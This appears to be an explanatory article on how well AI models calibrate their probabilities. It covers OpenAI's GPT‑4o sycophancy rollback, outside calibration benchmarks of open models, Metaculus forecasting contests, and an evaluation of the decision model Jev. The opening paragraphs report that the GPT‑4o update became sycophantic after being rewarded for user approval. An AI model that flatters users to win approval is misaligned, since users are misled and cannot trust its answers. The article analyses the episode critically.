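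OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its tests on stored prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured users' approval. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also gave sycophantic replies higher ratings.

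By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its GPT‑4o update. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised that problems such as hallucination and deception could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

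The episode fits the theory that rewarding approval can make a model sycophantic, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and the rollback reversed all these changes at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward. The company's reward signals already took account of what users like before the update, yet the previous version was more balanced. This suggests that the weight given to approval mattered more than whether approval was rewarded at all.

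### Calibration of current general models

Developers seldom publish calibration results, so outside tests are important. Open models are the easiest to test because anyone can read their output probabilities.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested several open general models, including Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Their three main sets of questions covered decisions in simulated workflows such as invoice processing, requests to a virtual assistant that fall under 150 headings, and social-science tasks such as predicting whether an online discussion will turn into a personal attack. The researchers either asked the model to write a probability for each option or read the token probabilities of the options' labels. The table gives the ECE:

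| Model and type of confidence | Workflow decisions | Assistant requests | Social-science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 10.6% | 2.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B, token probabilities | 24.4% | 5.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stated | 12.6% | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token probabilities | 6.1% | 4.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stated after reasoning | 12.9% | 3.8% | 27.1% |

Results varied more between tasks than between models. Gemma was correct about 94% of the time on the assistant requests but only 47% to 66% on the individual social-science tasks, and its confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy.

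Neither stated confidence nor token probability was reliably better calibrated. Gemma gave its top option a token probability of at least 99.9% in 78% of the workflow decisions, so its stated confidence was much better calibrated. On the same decisions, Qwen's token probabilities were better calibrated than its stated confidence.

The comparison of Qwen with and without reasoning uses the same weights, so different training can't explain the results. Reasoning changed calibration only slightly, but it made the model less likely to decline. When Rafe and Das added an "out of scope" option to the 150 headings, Qwen chose it for 88.0% of the unsuitable requests without reasoning and 66.5% with reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar drop in abstention, but the models they compared also differed in their training.

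### Forecasting contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people submit bots, programs that use language models to forecast real events. Some of these bots are built on large commercial models. Metaculus compares the best bots with professional forecasters.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 70%, the professionals gain 13 points.

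Metaculus's analysis of the spring contest warned against calling the result a tie, even though the difference between the teams wasn't statistically significant. The results on the 99 questions were consistent with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

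The bots' results also don't measure the calibration of any one language model. According to its maker, the winning bot in spring ran several kinds of search in parallel, could use several models and combined forecasts from multiple runs. Metaculus then took the median of the ten bots' probabilities as the team's forecast for each yes-or-no question. Against the professionals, the best bot alone did about 2.5 points worse than teams of two to ten bots, though the difference could be noise.

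Metaculus also enters simpler bots, most of which give one model a standard prompt and a summary of the news. In spring, only one of these, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, reached the top 20, and none reached the top ten. The systems that competitors build around a model therefore seem to matter, but nobody knows which parts help. Some competitors cap their forecasts to avoid extreme values, while others push them further from 50%. A Metaculus survey found no significant link between either adjustment and a bot's score, but it covered only about 40 bots.

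In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI systems had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on that benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. It also says that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

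These contests show that systems built on models with ordinary post-training can forecast about as accurately as experts, so preference and correctness training have not removed the information needed for good probabilities. But a log score depends on knowledge of the events as well as calibration, so a near-tie isn't enough to determine how well calibrated the bots were.

### What Jev returns

TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer. It is the first product sold as trained for calibrated decisions. A developer sends Jev some data, such as a customer's message and order record, together with questions of three main types:

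- A Choice selects one of up to 255 options and gives a probability for each.
- A Score places the data on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels.
- A Noul gives the probability that a statement about the data is true.

The refund shop could ask in one request whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement, how angry the message sounds, and whether it mentions damage. Jev answers each question independently. The shop's software then checks whether the customer is eligible and decides what to do.

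A Choice also returns a confidence value, which is easy to mistake for the probability of being right. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from Jev's documentation. With K options and a top probability of p,

confidence = (Kp − 1) / (K − 1)

Confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when Jev is certain. With two options, a probability of 90% corresponds to a confidence of 0.8. If the shop required a confidence of 0.9, it would be requiring a probability of 95% and would send too many messages to its employees.

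### Jev's calibration on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than $10 in total. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, and read its token probabilities for the options without letting it reason. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and lower on nine, with one tie. The 95% intervals did not overlap on only 11 of the datasets where Jev led, and they overlapped on all nine where Qwen led.

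Whether Jev was also better calibrated depends on how one averages the errors:

| Method of averaging ECE | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers from 22 multiple-choice datasets pooled | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| The same 22 datasets, each counted equally | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| 33 datasets, including yes-or-no questions, each counted equally | 7.4% | 7.5% |

The 6.8% is the average of the paper's per-dataset figures for Qwen. Three large datasets supply 63% of the pooled answers. One of them, Belebele, tests reading in 122 language varieties. Jev's ECE on Belebele was 1.5%, and Qwen's was 8.1%. Jev's lead in the first row therefore comes mainly from large multilingual datasets. The equal averages are a better guide for a developer whose task resembles none of those datasets.

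Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 multiple-choice datasets, especially those where it was often wrong. On a set of social media posts labelled by emotion, it was right 58.5% of the time and had an ECE of 27.9%. Some of that error may come from the labels, which the dataset's creators took from hashtags. If a hashtag gives the wrong emotion, a confident correct answer is counted as a mistake.

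When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev one yes-or-no question at a time, its average probability of "yes" was slightly too low, at 46.5% compared with an actual rate of 51.8%. When they asked about many labels at once, such as whether a comment expresses each of 28 emotions, the average was much too high, at 20.9% compared with an actual rate of 4.1%. For 28 labels, that average amounts to about six expected labels when only about one applies. Jev answers each question in isolation, so its probabilities can't reflect the fact that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions. Qwen made the same kind of error but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 11.9% compared with Jev's 16.8%.

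A developer with labelled examples can reduce the harm by choosing a separate threshold for each label. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, this raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 0.58 to 0.76. F1 penalizes both missed terms and false alarms.

Good calibration on single decisions also didn't carry over to sequences of decisions. In ALFWorld, a text game where a model chooses a series of actions to complete household tasks, Jev completed 35% of the tasks and Qwen 55%. Jev gave its chosen actions an average probability of 43%, but they matched an expert program's only 18% of the time. Some of the actions that didn't match may have been just as good.

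The researchers could calculate the best moves on FrozenLake's slippery grid exactly, which avoids that uncertainty. Jev's average probability was 70% for right moves and 69% for wrong ones, so its confidence didn't help identify mistakes. It did much better at blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best action. When Jev gave an action a probability of at least 90%, that action was right 99.9% of the time.

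### Acting only on confident answers

In selective prediction, software acts on the answers a model is most confident about and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. Deußer and colleagues tested this on Banking77, a set of 3,076 questions from bank customers to be sorted under 77 headings. Jev chose the right heading for 79.7% of them, and for 96.3% of the half it was most confident about. That half contained about 57 errors and the other half about 570, so a bank whose staff checked only the less confident half would catch roughly nine in ten errors.

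Qwen scored 94.5% on the half of its answers with the highest confidence. Selecting that half depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so this test doesn't require calibration. Calibration matters when a company has to choose a confidence threshold without labelled examples.

Rafe and Das measured how many answers each model could give while keeping errors to 5% of the answers it gave:

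| Model | ECE on workflow decisions | Workflow decisions answered | Assistant requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3.3% | 13% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token probabilities | 6.1% | 42% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 10.6% | 12% | 97% |

Qwen had almost twice Jev's ECE on the workflow decisions but could handle over three times as many. Its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure. The reference answers for these decisions, however, came from a smaller language model. When the dataset's creators sampled that model again, it agreed with the reference answers only 73.5% of the time, so some of the measured errors may reflect noise in the reference answers.

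The table's figures are optimistic because the test answers were used to find the threshold. When Rafe and Das chose the threshold on separate data, Jev answered 17% of the workflow decisions and got 5.8% of those answers wrong, slightly more than the target. A stricter method gives 90% confidence that the long-run error rate is at most 5%, provided future cases resemble the calibration data. With that method, Jev answered only 8% of the workflow decisions and 53% of the assistant requests.

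A threshold chosen for ordinary requests doesn't reliably reject out-of-scope ones. With the threshold set for 5% errors, Jev still assigned 31% of the out-of-scope requests to one of the 150 headings. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option and choosing the threshold again reduced this to 19.5%.

### When "yes" labels the wrong description

Each option in a request can have a short name and a longer description. In one experiment, Rafe and Das swapped the names "yes" and "no" while leaving the descriptions unchanged. In the refund shop, the option described as "the customer wants a refund" would then be named "no". A model that relied on the descriptions would choose the same description as before the swap.

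On the workflow questions with two options, Jev switched to the other description in 50.5% of cases after the names were swapped, while repeating a request changed about 1% of its answers. On two sets of social-science questions, it switched in 84% and 97% of cases. Before the swap, Jev gave a case where the positive description applied a higher probability than one where it didn't 89% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 31% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Jev's probabilities had therefore largely followed the names instead of the descriptions.

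The swapped questions are deliberately confusing, and general models also did poorly on them. Gemma-4-31B changed 17% of its answers to the workflow questions, while Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B changed between 40% and 49%. Four open decision models changed only between 4% and 7%, so the weakness isn't inherent to decision models. Developers can largely avoid it in Jev by using neutral names such as "0" and "1", which left its answers almost unchanged. But few developers would think to test this, and sensitivity to names can make a probability misleading even if the model was well calibrated on its vendor's own questions.

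### Classifiers trained on each task

For a company with labelled examples, the main alternative to Jev is a classifier trained on them. Rafe and Das fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with under half a billion parameters that assigns labels instead of writing text, separately for each task:

| Task | Jev | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Assistant requests | 91.3% | 95.3% |
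| Banking77 | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 60.4% | 75.6% |
| Politeness | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Discussions that turn hostile | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Positions of power | 60.8% | 58.6% |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. The classifier was also better calibrated on Banking77 (ECE of 2.2% versus 7.3%) and on the Reddit comments (11.0% versus 20.3%).

This comparison favours the classifier, since Jev had no training examples from the user. A new shop has no labelled messages, and one that often changes its options would have to keep retraining a classifier. But a company still needs some labelled cases to check whether Jev's probabilities are calibrated for its own task. On the social-science tasks, Jev's pooled ECE was 25.1% as delivered and 3.8% after Rafe and Das fitted one temperature per task on labelled examples.

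Jev's clearest advantages are price and speed. It cost $0.008 per thousand workflow decisions, while reading Gemma-4-31B's token probabilities on a rented processor cost $0.022. Jev took 0.14 seconds per request and Gemma took 0.67. In a case study published by TypeSafe, the recruitment company Jack & Jill replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev to shortlist candidates, and its token cost fell by 88%. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini, which was not a significant difference.

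### Evidence for a third branch

Almeida argues that calibrated decisions are a separate target that needs its own kind of training. If so, a model trained for that target should be clearly better calibrated than general models on most tasks. Jev was clearly better calibrated than Qwen3.8-27B when Deußer and colleagues pooled all the multiple-choice answers, but about equal when they gave every dataset the same weight.

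Calibration can still be a useful target. Qwen's probabilities came from a single pass with no written reasoning. This avoids the problem Yaldiz and colleagues found, where the final token merely repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Ordinary chat users don't see these probabilities, so much of Jev's appeal may come from an interface that makes probabilities easy to use. Another company could build such an interface around a general model.

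Comparing Jev with Qwen also can't isolate the effect of RLCD, because TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's size, architecture or training data. If Jev is much larger than Qwen, size may explain its higher accuracy. Jev's calibration may also come partly from a temperature applied after training. Rafe and Das note that TypeSafe doesn't disclose the temperature it uses.

Open decision models allow a somewhat better comparison, because outsiders can test them against the models they started from. Rafe and Das compared five models built on versions of Qwen3.5 with their starting models. All five were better calibrated on the workflow decisions, but worse at predicting which discussions would turn hostile. One of them, Kev-9B, comes with a fixed temperature that its developer fitted on questions with few options. Applying that temperature to the assistant requests, which have 150 options, raised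 its ECE from 5% to 38%.

Undisclosed training data also make it hard to interpret Jev's results on public tests. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in English, Jev scored 94.3% in subjects that require calculation and 91.3% in the others. Qwen3.8-27B did worse in the calculation subjects, as expected, scoring 74.7% against 83.0% in the others. On C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, Jev also did worse in the calculation subjects.

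Deußer and colleagues tested whether Jev had memorized the positions of the correct answers by moving every option to a different letter. Its accuracy on the calculation questions stayed at 94.3%. When they removed the questions and left only the options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Jev's high accuracy therefore depends on seeing the questions, but it may still have memorized question-answer pairs in training. The researchers consider exposure to MMLU the most plausible explanation for the high accuracy, although they can't rule out real skill.

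Memorization would also make Jev look better calibrated, because a model that remembers an answer can be certain and right. Its low ECE on MMLU, 2.5%, may therefore not indicate how well calibrated it is on questions it has never seen. Deußer and colleagues suggest changing the numbers in the calculation questions as a decisive test, since a memorized answer would then be wrong.
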